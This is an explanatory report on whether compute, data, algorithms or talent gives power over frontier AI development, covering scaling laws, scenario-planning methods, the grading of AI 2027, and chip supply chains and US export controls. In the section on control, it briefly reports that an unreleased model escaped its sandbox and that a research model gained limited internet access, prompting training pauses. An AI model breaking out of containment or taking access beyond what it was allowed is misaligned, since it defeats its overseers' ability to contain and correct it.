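# Which inputs decide who controls advanced AI: data, talent, compute and algorithms

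## The four inputs and what it means to control AI development

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems of its time. It can write text and software, interpret images and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models from four inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Data is the text, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Talent is the people who know how to use the other three inputs.

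Anyone who can supply or withhold one of these inputs has some influence over who builds advanced AI, how fast, and for whom. That influence varies widely between inputs, and it depends on more than how important the input is to the model.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large network of simple processing units. What it has learned is stored in the strengths of the connections between them, which engineers call weights, or parameters. During training, the model makes a guess about a piece of data, and a learning algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights so that the next guess is slightly better. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times.

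The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into six stages. In the first, data collection and curation, teams gather examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a format the model can learn from. This stage requires a lot of human labour as well as data.

Pre-training comes next and needs very large amounts of compute and data. The model trains on billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model means repeatedly predicting the next word. A run lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which developers either own or rent. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way.

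Developers then refine the base model in post-training, which needs less compute but a lot of labour. In one common technique, human annotators rate the model's answers and training rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. For mathematics and code, developers can reward correct answers instead. Synthetic data, which algorithms generate, is replacing some of the human work.

During system integration, the developer connects the model to other software. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Deployment puts the system into use. The developer can keep the weights private and sell access through a website or a programming interface, or publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Every answer uses compute, and "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate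 steps before answering, use more. After release, developers collect user feedback and keep adjusting the product.

Algorithms and talent play a part in all of these stages. The inputs also depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, so a developer needs chips to find better algorithms as well as to run the ones it has.

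### From the AI triad to four inputs

Lists of AI's inputs usually start from Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a paper for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Buchanan summarised modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Compute, algorithms and data make up his triad. His example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its engineers assembled almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, devised an algorithm with some 175 billion parameters, and ran it on high-performance computers for days.

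The triad lists what a machine needs to learn, but leaves out the people who combine those inputs and the money that pays for them. Other lists add one or both. CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* lists research funding, private investment and the workforce of researchers and engineers alongside chips, data and algorithms. Capital matters because frontier training is expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million, and projections for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) sorts four possible futures of the AI market partly by whether such capital barriers stay high. Other lists add energy, because data centres need large supplies of it.

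Talent is a separate input because a company can own its chips and data and still lose its researchers to a competitor. Energy reaches a model only through the chips it powers, so it makes sense to count it as part of compute. Capital is not a separate input either, because it contributes to training only by buying the others, and it gives power only to the extent that they are for sale.

### The three powers that make up control

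"Control" of AI development can mean the power to decide what developers build and how fast, to grant or refuse access to the resulting systems, or to keep rivals from building their own.

In 2026, OpenAI twice used its power to set the pace of AI development. In August, it paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment), Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused training of its most capable models again after a research model gained limited internet access in September, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). People disagree about whether a developer should hold this power more or less alone. Sharma and Monalisa object in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for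 AI?* that the firms deciding the pace are the ones that stand to gain from moving first.

Cursor, a coding tool, depended partly on access to OpenAI's models. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would end that access on 12 November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). OpenAI reversed the decision on 2 December. Under the new agreement, the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps the models and gets more of them, and OpenAI gets stronger protections over how SpaceX uses the models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The protections over outputs matter because a customer can use outputs to train a competing model, a technique known as distillation, so selling access also gives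 customers some of the means to catch up with the developer.

American export policy is the clearest case of the power to keep rivals from building advanced AI. US law lets the Commerce Department block exports of advanced AI chips without congressional approval (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). In December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three further bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package when Eastland described the deal in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

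Different organizations can hold these powers. The Commerce Department sells no chips and trains no frontier models, yet it can obstruct a Chinese developer in a way that OpenAI cannot. OpenAI can cut off a customer but cannot stop that customer from buying from Anthropic.

### Necessary, productive or scarce

People arguing about which input "matters most" often conflate three questions. The first is whether developers could build the model without the input. The second is how much the model improves when they have more of it. The third is whether the input is scarce enough, and easy enough to keep from others, to give its holder power over them.

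A formula helps to keep these apart. Researchers have measured how a language model's prediction error falls as developers scale it up, and a widely cited version, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022, has this form:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$L$ is the error, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, $A$ and $B$ are constants, and $E$ is the error that no amount of scaling removes. Compute has no term of its own, but it limits how large a model a developer can train and for how long.

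The formula shows that data is necessary, because the data term grows without limit as $D$ shrinks towards zero, and no number of parameters makes up for it. The formula also shows how much each input contributes. Doubling the data cuts the data term by about 18 per cent, and doubling the parameters cuts the parameter term by about 21 per cent, so each further doubling reduces the error by a smaller absolute amount. The formula does not measure power. $D$ has the same effect on the error whether it stands for text that anyone can download or for records that one company keeps private, but only the private records can be withheld from a rival.

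An input can be indispensable and still give nobody control. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design underneath most of today's leading models, in 2017. A frontier developer can hardly do without it at present, but one company's use of it doesn't prevent anyone else's, and Google cannot take back what it published. An input can also give control without making models more capable. For example, a utility can stop a data centre by refusing it a grid connection.

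Growth rates also have no direct bearing on who can shut out whom. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold, while algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a method needs for a given result) has improved two- to sixfold. These rates are relevant to what drives progress, and a separate literature studies how much of that progress each input explains.

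### Do the owners of the inputs choose the objectives?

In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) draws a much tighter link between inputs and power. He starts from the textbook definition of an AI system as one that takes in data and chooses actions to maximise a measurable objective. He argues that controversial systems usually do what their owners want, so most public criticism misses the point by treating AI's harms as failures to hit the objective. For example, software that screens out job applicants who seem likely to join a union may work perfectly well. The employer and the applicants want different things, so the issue is who chose the software's objective.

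In Kasy's view, whoever controls the "means of prediction" (data, compute, expertise and energy) controls AI. His list omits algorithms. He reads the research on scaling as showing that clever design alone could not win the AI race, and that the winner needed massive amounts of compute and data. The cost of acquiring them pushed out universities and other non-commercial builders and left a small number of firms in charge. Kasy thinks owners influence language models mainly through post-training, where the developer decides which answers to reward. He cites Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk controls, which he says came to regularly produce far-right and antisemitic posts.

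This argument is weakest where it moves from holding an input to choosing the objective, since law and corporate governance can separate the two. Shareholders put up a company's capital, but directors and managers run it. A chip owner can lease out its machines, and the lease does not in itself entitle the owner to decide what the tenant's model optimises for. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch. SpaceX also owns Grok, a direct competitor of Anthropic's Claude.

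Kasy's own discussion of data supports this point. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people something close to property rights over their personal data, but he argues that these rights do little to protect them. Suppose a health insurer persuades some people to share their records under a strict guarantee of anonymity. It learns which publicly visible traits predict a disease, and can then refuse cover to everybody with those traits, including people who never shared anything. All of these people owned their data, but none had any say in the objective it was used for. Kasy would presumably reply that scattered owners do not control data in his sense, which seems right. In that case, "control" means the practical ability to withhold an input from someone who needs it, and ownership is only one way to get it.

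Much of his argument still holds on this narrower reading. A landlord can threaten to end a lease when it comes up for renewal. That threat is a veto, and it gives the landlord a say over the tenant's objectives only if the tenant has nowhere else to go, so the argument again depends on scarcity. His remedy also assumes that ownership can be separated from the choice of objectives. He wants the people whom AI systems affect to help set the objectives, for example through panels chosen by lot, as juries are. How far today's laws and company structures achieve this separation depends on who can overrule a developer in practice.

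### A starting hypothesis

If scarcity and excludability decide who gains power, four properties of an input should help predict who that will be. Rivalry is whether one party's use of the input prevents another's. Excludability is how easily the holder can keep others from using it. Mobility is how easily it moves between organisations and countries, and a mobile input is hard to keep. Time to acquire is how long a rival would need to replace the input if it were refused access. Refusal does little harm to a rival that can find a replacement within a month.

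The ratings below are a hypothesis to test against evidence, based on reasoning about the nature of each input rather than on measurement. They imply that compute gives its holders the strongest power to shut others out. Talent comes next, though much of its power belongs to the researchers themselves. Data and algorithms give lasting power only to those who keep them private. Evidence that excluded developers can easily rent the chips they are barred from buying would count heavily against this ranking, as would evidence that private data or secret methods keep a developer ahead of rivals with equal compute.

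| Input | Rivalry | Excludability | Mobility | Time to acquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High: a chip busy with one job is closed to others | High: sellers, landlords and governments can all refuse | Low for data centres, higher for chips; customers can rent from abroad | Years to build, much less to rent if capacity is free |
| Data | Low: copies cost almost nothing | Low for public text, high for private records | High, within legal limits | Weeks for public text, years for records of a company's own users |
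| Algorithms | None | Low after publication, moderate while secret | High: methods travel with papers and with people | Months to copy, unpredictable to invent |
| Talent | High: a researcher usually works for one employer at a time | Moderate: employers can bind staff by contract but cannot stop them from quitting | High between firms, lower across borders | Months to hire, years to train |

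## How scenario methods compare possible futures

The table above rates compute, data, algorithms and talent roughly as they are now, and these ratings could change within a few years. If developers built far more data centres than they could fill, for instance, owning chips would give a company much less power to shut out its rivals. Planners can prepare for such changes by trying to forecast which will happen, or by describing several possible futures and asking what each would mean. The second method is called scenario planning. Each scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, not a prediction.

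### Why planners avoid a single forecast

Nobody has a record of earlier transitions to advanced AI, so there are no past frequencies to work from. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check a 30 per cent chance of rain against thousands of similar days.

Military planners had the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. The article *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes how analysts at RAND, a research organisation that the US Air Force set up after the Second World War, first tried to calculate the best strategy for a nuclear war. Under their model, which gave no weight to the pilots' lives, the best strategy was to send a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers against Soviet air defences with no bombs on board, because the United States had too little fissile material to arm them.

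Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, began using invented histories in the 1950s, according to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014). By describing alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union, he convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some much better than others.

In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn described scenarios as "attempts to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to a given situation. He saw them as artificial case histories that analysts could study when they had too few real ones. Writing a scenario also made analysts deal with details they could avoid in an abstract discussion. Kahn accepted that scenarios may not help with the possibilities they leave out. He also advised against writing only the most plausible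 ones, because real events often seem implausible, sometimes even after they happen.

Pierre Wack, an economist who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell from 1971 to 1981, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually fairly accurate. Companies come to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail at turning points, when errors do the most harm. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts put US economic growth in 1982 at 2.1 per cent. The economy shrank by 1.8 per cent.

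The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, gives a similar reason for using scenarios in AI policy. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes "deep uncertainty", in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that more data and calculated probabilities cannot resolve it.

People can put a probability on any event they can define precisely, and some do it well. Scoblic and Tetlock report that the best forecasters in a US intelligence tournament scored 30 per cent better than CIA analysts who had access to classified information. But when such forecasters look three to five years ahead, their results become hard to tell from random guessing. The case for scenarios is therefore strongest for distant questions that are hard to define, such as who will control advanced AI in 2030.

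### The two-by-two matrix

The best-known scenario method starts from two critical uncertainties, which are factors that are highly uncertain and matter greatly to the outcome. The planner picks two opposite outcomes for each factor and combines them to get four possible worlds. The planner then works backwards from each world to find a believable series of events that could have produced it, which practitioners call backcasting.

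Around 1970, Wack, at Shell's French subsidiary, combined two uncertainties to produce four possible futures. One uncertainty was whether natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be plentiful. The other was whether France would keep an oil regime that favoured national companies or liberalise it to fit European Community policy. Wack found the four futures of little use. They led to simplistic strategies that conflicted with one another, and working out each in the detail of a normal company plan would have almost quadrupled the work.

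Shell's top managers had the same trouble with a broader set of four scenarios the following year. They were used to uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk millions of dollars on an oil well. But they could use a geologist's theories to help judge a well, and they had nothing comparable for judging the scenarios. Wack concluded that planners had to explain what was driving events and separate what was still uncertain from what was already determined. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which one can confidently predict that something extraordinary will happen days later in the cities downstream.

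His team therefore looked at what each oil-producing country wanted. None had both ample reserves and a use for much more revenue, so none had a good reason to keep raising output as fast as demand was growing. In 1972 the team presented Shell's managers with several futures in which oil ran short and others in which it stayed plentiful. One of the plentiful futures required three very unlikely things to happen together. Explorers would have to find enough oil in every major region, producing countries would have to pump it as fast as consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt the supply, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 per cent chance of yielding enough oil. With just three regions and independent chances, the probability of success in all of them would have been 2.7 per cent.

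This is an argument from probability. Wack also considered the shortage the most likely outcome in 1972, and by 1973 he thought it was certain and doubted only its timing and size. Harvard Business Review (2013) later wrote that Shell-style scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". That is hard to reconcile with Wack's account, because Shell's most famous success came from predicting a shortage and using scenarios to persuade managers to take the prediction seriously.

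The 1972 scenarios only partly persuaded Shell. In the months after the presentation, no more than a third of its critical decision centres were acting on them. The oil shortage arrived in the autumn of 1973, two years earlier than the scenarios had projected. Wack's article is a participant's account of his own work and has no comparison group, so readers cannot tell from it how much better Shell did because of the scenarios.

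### Morphological analysis

Two uncertainties are too few for a question about four inputs, but morphological analysis works with any number. The planner lists every combination of outcomes and removes those whose outcomes contradict each other. If each of $n$ uncertainties has two outcomes, there are $2^n$ combinations, so five uncertainties give 32 and nine give 512.

Nine uncertainties with two possible outcomes each produce 512 futures, too many to consider carefully one at a time, so planners usually test small groups of outcomes. If two outcomes cannot occur together, they discard every combination that contains both. For $n$ uncertainties, there are $2n(n-1)$ pairs to check, which is only 40 for five uncertainties and 144 for nine.

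In 2023, the Government Office for Science used this method and expert workshops to build possible futures for AI. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) drew on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. The team listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

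The team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. It admitted that this was unrealistically binary, but the limit of two kept the number of combinations down to 32. The team compared every outcome with every other and struck out combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found sufficiently diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a full story for each, restoring much of the detail that the binary choices had left out.

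The experts were not voting on likelihood, so the five scenarios they chose are not necessarily more probable than the eight they did not. The team also left out largely benign futures and any new action by the UK government, because it wanted ministers to test their policies against difficult conditions. The number of bad outcomes in the set is therefore not a measure of danger.

The way the office grouped its factors is the bigger problem for working out which input decides control. One end of its ownership axis combined control by big technology companies with a limited supply of data, chips and algorithms, while the other combined many small developers with an unlimited supply of all three. The axis could not represent a world with plenty of data and very few chips, and neither end mentioned talent.

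In June 2026 the office published a revised set. It separated job losses from the use of AI, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and moved limits on inputs from the ownership heading to the capability heading. The office now scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5 relative to what it considers plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than today's.

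The new scale allows finer comparisons. For example, the scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 3 and Open Frontier scores 5 for how widely frontier development and access are spread. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations. The team rewrote its scenarios with new evidence rather than working down from a list of that length. It kept many of the earlier themes and added a more hopeful future called Augmented Growth. The Government Office for Science also generally assumed that more capable AI would be more widely used, but warned that this might be wrong.

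*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives more of the reasons for removing combinations. The centre started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. It ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without that speedup, because it thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as an urgent enough security matter. It also left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, which it thought were plausible but less relevant to policymakers than futures with it.

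A future may be missing from a published set because the set's makers thought it impossible, or only because they thought it less useful to write about. The centre also left chip supply and the shortage of training data out of its nine questions because it considered them upstream causes. As in the British set, a reader cannot vary one input and hold the others fixed.

### A worked example with four inputs

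A small grid is enough to compare possible futures. Suppose by 2030 each of the four inputs is either scarce or abundant. Compute is scarce if a developer cannot buy or rent enough for a frontier training run without the consent of a few suppliers or governments. Data is scarce if the material that most improves frontier models is held in private collections. Algorithms are scarce if the best methods stay secret inside a few companies. Talent is scarce if few people can run frontier training and a handful of companies employ most of them. "Abundant" means the opposite in each case.

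Four inputs with two states each give 16 combinations and 24 pairs of outcomes to check.

| Inputs | Both scarce | First scarce, second abundant | First abundant, second scarce | Both abundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and data | Keep: different parties can hold each | Keep: anyone can download text, few can train on it | Remove: spare compute can produce data | Keep: no conflict |
| Compute and algorithms | Keep: companies with chips can also have secrets | Keep: published methods still need chips | Keep: renting chips does not reveal a rival's methods | Keep: no conflict |
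| Compute and talent | Keep: experts gather where the chips are | Keep: skilled people can lack machine time | Keep: rented chips come without experts | Keep: no conflict |
| Data and algorithms | Keep: one company can guard both | Keep: publishing a method opens nobody's records | Keep: public text does not reveal how to train on it | Keep: no conflict |
| Data and talent | Keep: one company can have the records and the staff | Keep: staff who leave cannot lawfully take the records | Keep: free text does not teach anyone to run a training project | Keep: no conflict |
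| Algorithms and talent | Keep: the few who know the methods work for a few companies | Remove: people carry methods between employers | Keep: reading a method is easier than making it work | Keep: no conflict |

Secret algorithms are hard to reconcile with abundant talent. If many people could run frontier training and change jobs freely, they would take the best methods with them, and no company could expect to keep a secret for years. Ruling out this pair eliminates four of the 16 combinations.

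Abundant compute is also unlikely to occur with scarce data, because a developer with spare chips can have a model generate practice problems, attempt them, and keep the answers that a program can verify. Excluding this pairing removes another three combinations and leaves nine.

In one of the nine scenarios, compute is the only scarce input. Anyone can find the data, read the methods and hire the staff, but few can get enough chips. Chipmakers, data-centre owners and governments that license exports can each keep a developer from building a frontier model. Developers that get chips decide what to build and whom to sell it to, but a supplier that disapproves can threaten to cut them off.

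In another of the remaining futures, compute and data are abundant but algorithms and talent are scarce. An export ban on chips would achieve little, because its target could rent the computing power it needed. The companies that knew the algorithms would have most of the control, but they would have to share some with their researchers, who could resign or start a competitor.

If data, talent, compute and algorithms are all abundant, nobody can stop a rival from building advanced AI just by withholding one of them. A company can refuse to serve a customer, but the customer can go elsewhere. A developer that pauses its own work does little to slow anyone else. Governments could still pass laws about how people build and use AI, though they would have far more developers to supervise.

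Most of these conclusions follow from how the example defines scarcity, so it cannot establish which input matters most in reality. But it shows how much can depend on one judgement about plausibility. Ruling out futures that combine abundant compute with scarce data means that data is never the only scarce input in the remaining futures, so the owners of private records never have sole control.

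Yet the reason for ruling out that pair is fairly weak. A program can check a proof or code, but no amount of computing power will reproduce the real medical histories of a hospital's patients. Someone who accepted this objection would restore the pair, which would make twelve futures, including one in which the owners of private data decide who can compete.

### AI 2027, a single story with dates

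*AI 2027* takes almost the opposite approach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 as one detailed story about the following three years, ending in AI far more capable than people. Its authors call it a scenario, but they included many numbers and dates so they could later compare it with events.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the results for the first year. For each numerical prediction, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo calculated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. A score of 1 meant progress was on schedule, and 0.5 meant it was half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later said it was closer to 75 per cent.

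Some predictions were much more accurate than others. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion. The story also gave its fictional leading company a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, but its authors now think the real lead among the top American companies was zero to two months. That error matters for control because a developer with a short lead has little power to set the pace alone.

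The overall score depends partly on the averaging method. The 65 per cent figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, a calculation separate from the later revision. This average is higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, where growth was mostly on schedule.

The authors graded their own work, and other people have questioned how much the grades mean. In *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a prediction from April about that summer does not deserve much credit. The commenter also noted that the authors had always described the story as faster than their median expectation. If so, a score below 100 per cent is partly what they expected, which makes it harder to tell how wrong they were.

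Kokotajlo has a longer record from *What 2026 Looks Like*, another single story, which he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of *AI 2027*, praises the earlier story's accuracy but lists several mistakes. For example, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, a major instrument of control, but he expected this in mid-2024, about two years after it happened in late 2022.

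Forecasters can learn from the errors in a dated story. If events moved at 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, its rapid final stage would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff, the AI Futures Project moved that stage to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The Government Office for Science's set of scenarios is much harder to revise in this way, because the office expects the real future to contain elements of them all, so almost no event would count against them. But the set lets a minister ask how a policy would fare if progress slowed or if the leading companies lost their advantage, which a single story cannot do.

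### Evidence on whether scenarios improve judgement

Many forecasters think scenarios can do harm. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but it can also make the story easier to believe. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of someone who considers a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait more likely than a war with China from any cause. The first can't be more likely, because the second includes it.

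The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this mistake among professionals. In a 1983 study, they gave questions to 115 people at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate for the more detailed event was 0.47 per cent, more than three times the 0.14 per cent for the simpler one.

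For scenario exercises reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists work through detailed possible futures for countries such as Canada, including the secession of Quebec. The specialists came to see many of these futures as more likely, so much so that the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the flexible, open-minded experts, whose forecasts were otherwise better.

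Defenders of scenario planning reply that these criticisms miss the method's purpose. Kahn insisted that scenarios are not meant to predict, and that critics could not know in advance that a scenario was unrealistic, because the events had not happened yet. Hughes describes a related view in a literature review, that people gain more from taking part in the process than from the reliability of the finished scenarios.

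This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that scenarios are inaccurate. Tetlock's experiment shows that people should not infer probabilities from a scenario, and the Government Office for Science does not ask them to, but readers may do so anyway. The defence also depends on the claim that people make better plans after using scenarios, which researchers can test.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked practitioners to assess long-term investments before and after considering them in different scenarios. People tended to rate an investment more highly after a scenario in which it would be useful, and less highly after one in which it would not. Using several scenarios did not reliably change their confidence, but it did lead them to prefer more flexible options, which makes sense under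 uncertainty. The study could not show that these choices turned out better, because the results would have taken many years to arrive.

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Planners would first describe several possible futures, then write a cluster of short-term questions for each one whose answers would show whether events were moving towards it. Every question must pass what they call the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it means. For a future in which China dominates world affairs, they suggest asking whether its economy will grow by more than ten per cent in 2023 and whether it will control a particular island in the South China Sea by a given date. If forecasters raise their estimates across the whole cluster, planners can change their strategy before the larger change arrives.

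This is still a proposal, and the article gives evidence that trained forecasters can answer short-term questions well, but none that their answers reveal which distant future is coming. The method depends heavily on choosing questions whose answers distinguish one future from another. For the four-input example, one question might be whether a Chinese company that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips will match the top American model on a named test by the end of 2027. A "yes" would not settle whether compute is still scarce, because the company might have rented the same chips abroad or found a method that needs far fewer of them. Renting would suggest a weakness in export controls that a government could try to close, while a more efficient method would suggest a change in how much compute matters. The cluster would need further questions about rented chips and training costs to tell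 these explanations apart.

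## Compute and the power to withhold it

Barring rivals from buying chips would be a weak way to shut them out if they could easily rent the same chips. Until November 2026, US export law did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department has now moved to close that route with the latest in a series of rules meant to use the chip industry's concentration to control who can build frontier AI.

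### Four properties of compute

In a 2020 essay that CSET excerpted, Ben Buchanan, who described the AI triad, complained that policymakers treated computing power as a boring commodity. He thought it was "a powerful point of leverage between nations". He joined the White House the following year and worked on the first export controls on AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) later made the general case that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies make it.

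A large training cluster is hard to hide. Amazon announced one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It also needs permits, a grid connection and a very large building, which is usually visible in satellite images. Those images don't show what the chips are computing, however, and an owner could in principle build underground.

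Compute can be withheld because whoever has a chip can unplug it or cut its network cable. Nobody can withhold a published method this way. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Compute is also easy to measure. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and multiply by their published speed. There is no similar way to add up the talent of a research team, since citation counts favour older researchers and differ between fields.

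To show how concentrated the chip industry is, Sastry and colleagues compare it with nuclear technology. Only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls.

Sastry and colleagues rate the four inputs as follows:

| Input | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to measure | Few suppliers |
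|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements about how well a government could police each input, which is a slightly different question from who has power. Being able to find and count chips helps a government enforce a ban, but the ability to impose one comes from excludability and concentration. For example, a hospital can refuse to share its patient records even though no satellite could find them.

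Governments can also control AI chips without affecting most other computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind.

### From lithography machine to data centre

To make AI chips, chipmakers use lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine in the world. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. If ASML stopped selling them, chipmakers could keep producing for a while with the machines they had, but they couldn't add much capacity. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship EUV machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers print fine patterns with older machines in several passes, which is slower and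 wastes more chips.

The chips are then made in foundries, factories that produce other companies' designs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had a record 72.5 per cent of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent. These figures include ordinary chips for phones and cars. TSMC's share of advanced production is probably higher, since in 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the foundry market for the most advanced chips of the time.

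A designer that TSMC turned away would have to rework its chip for another company's process and then find a factory with room for it. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, had to do this after US rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020, and it turned to SMIC.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. Without this memory, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Only three companies make it in large volumes: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix had about 62 per cent of shipments in mid-2025, according to Counterpoint Research. If it refused to supply a customer, the other two could not quickly replace the lost supply.

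Nvidia designs most AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre graphics processors, the kind of chip most developers use for AI, above 90 per cent in 2023. That figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, so it could continue if Nvidia refused to sell to it. A start-up in the same position would have to rewrite its software for a different chip, and might still have to compete for manufacturing capacity at TSMC, which makes nearly all the alternatives as well as Nvidia's chips.

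Finally, a company installs the chips in a data centre and often rents them out. Amazon, the largest cloud provider, had about 29 per cent of the general cloud market in late 2025, according to Synergy Research. A customer that Amazon refuses can go to Microsoft, Google or a smaller company, so a refusal at this stage is the easiest to get around, at least while one of them has spare capacity.

The tightest bottlenecks are therefore the ones furthest from the AI developer. ASML and TSMC have little reason to turn away a paying customer, and in practice governments are the ones that use these bottlenecks to restrict supply. The United States makes no EUV machines, and most of the chips it wants to control come from Taiwan, so it relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to items made abroad using certain American technology or software.

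This is why Washington can forbid TSMC to make advanced AI chips for a Chinese company. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026), Buchanan says that the government negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and that a more aggressive policy would have used the same rule to ban almost all of those sales.

### How US controls changed from 2022 to 2026

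The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips need a licence. It uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The limit is 4,800.

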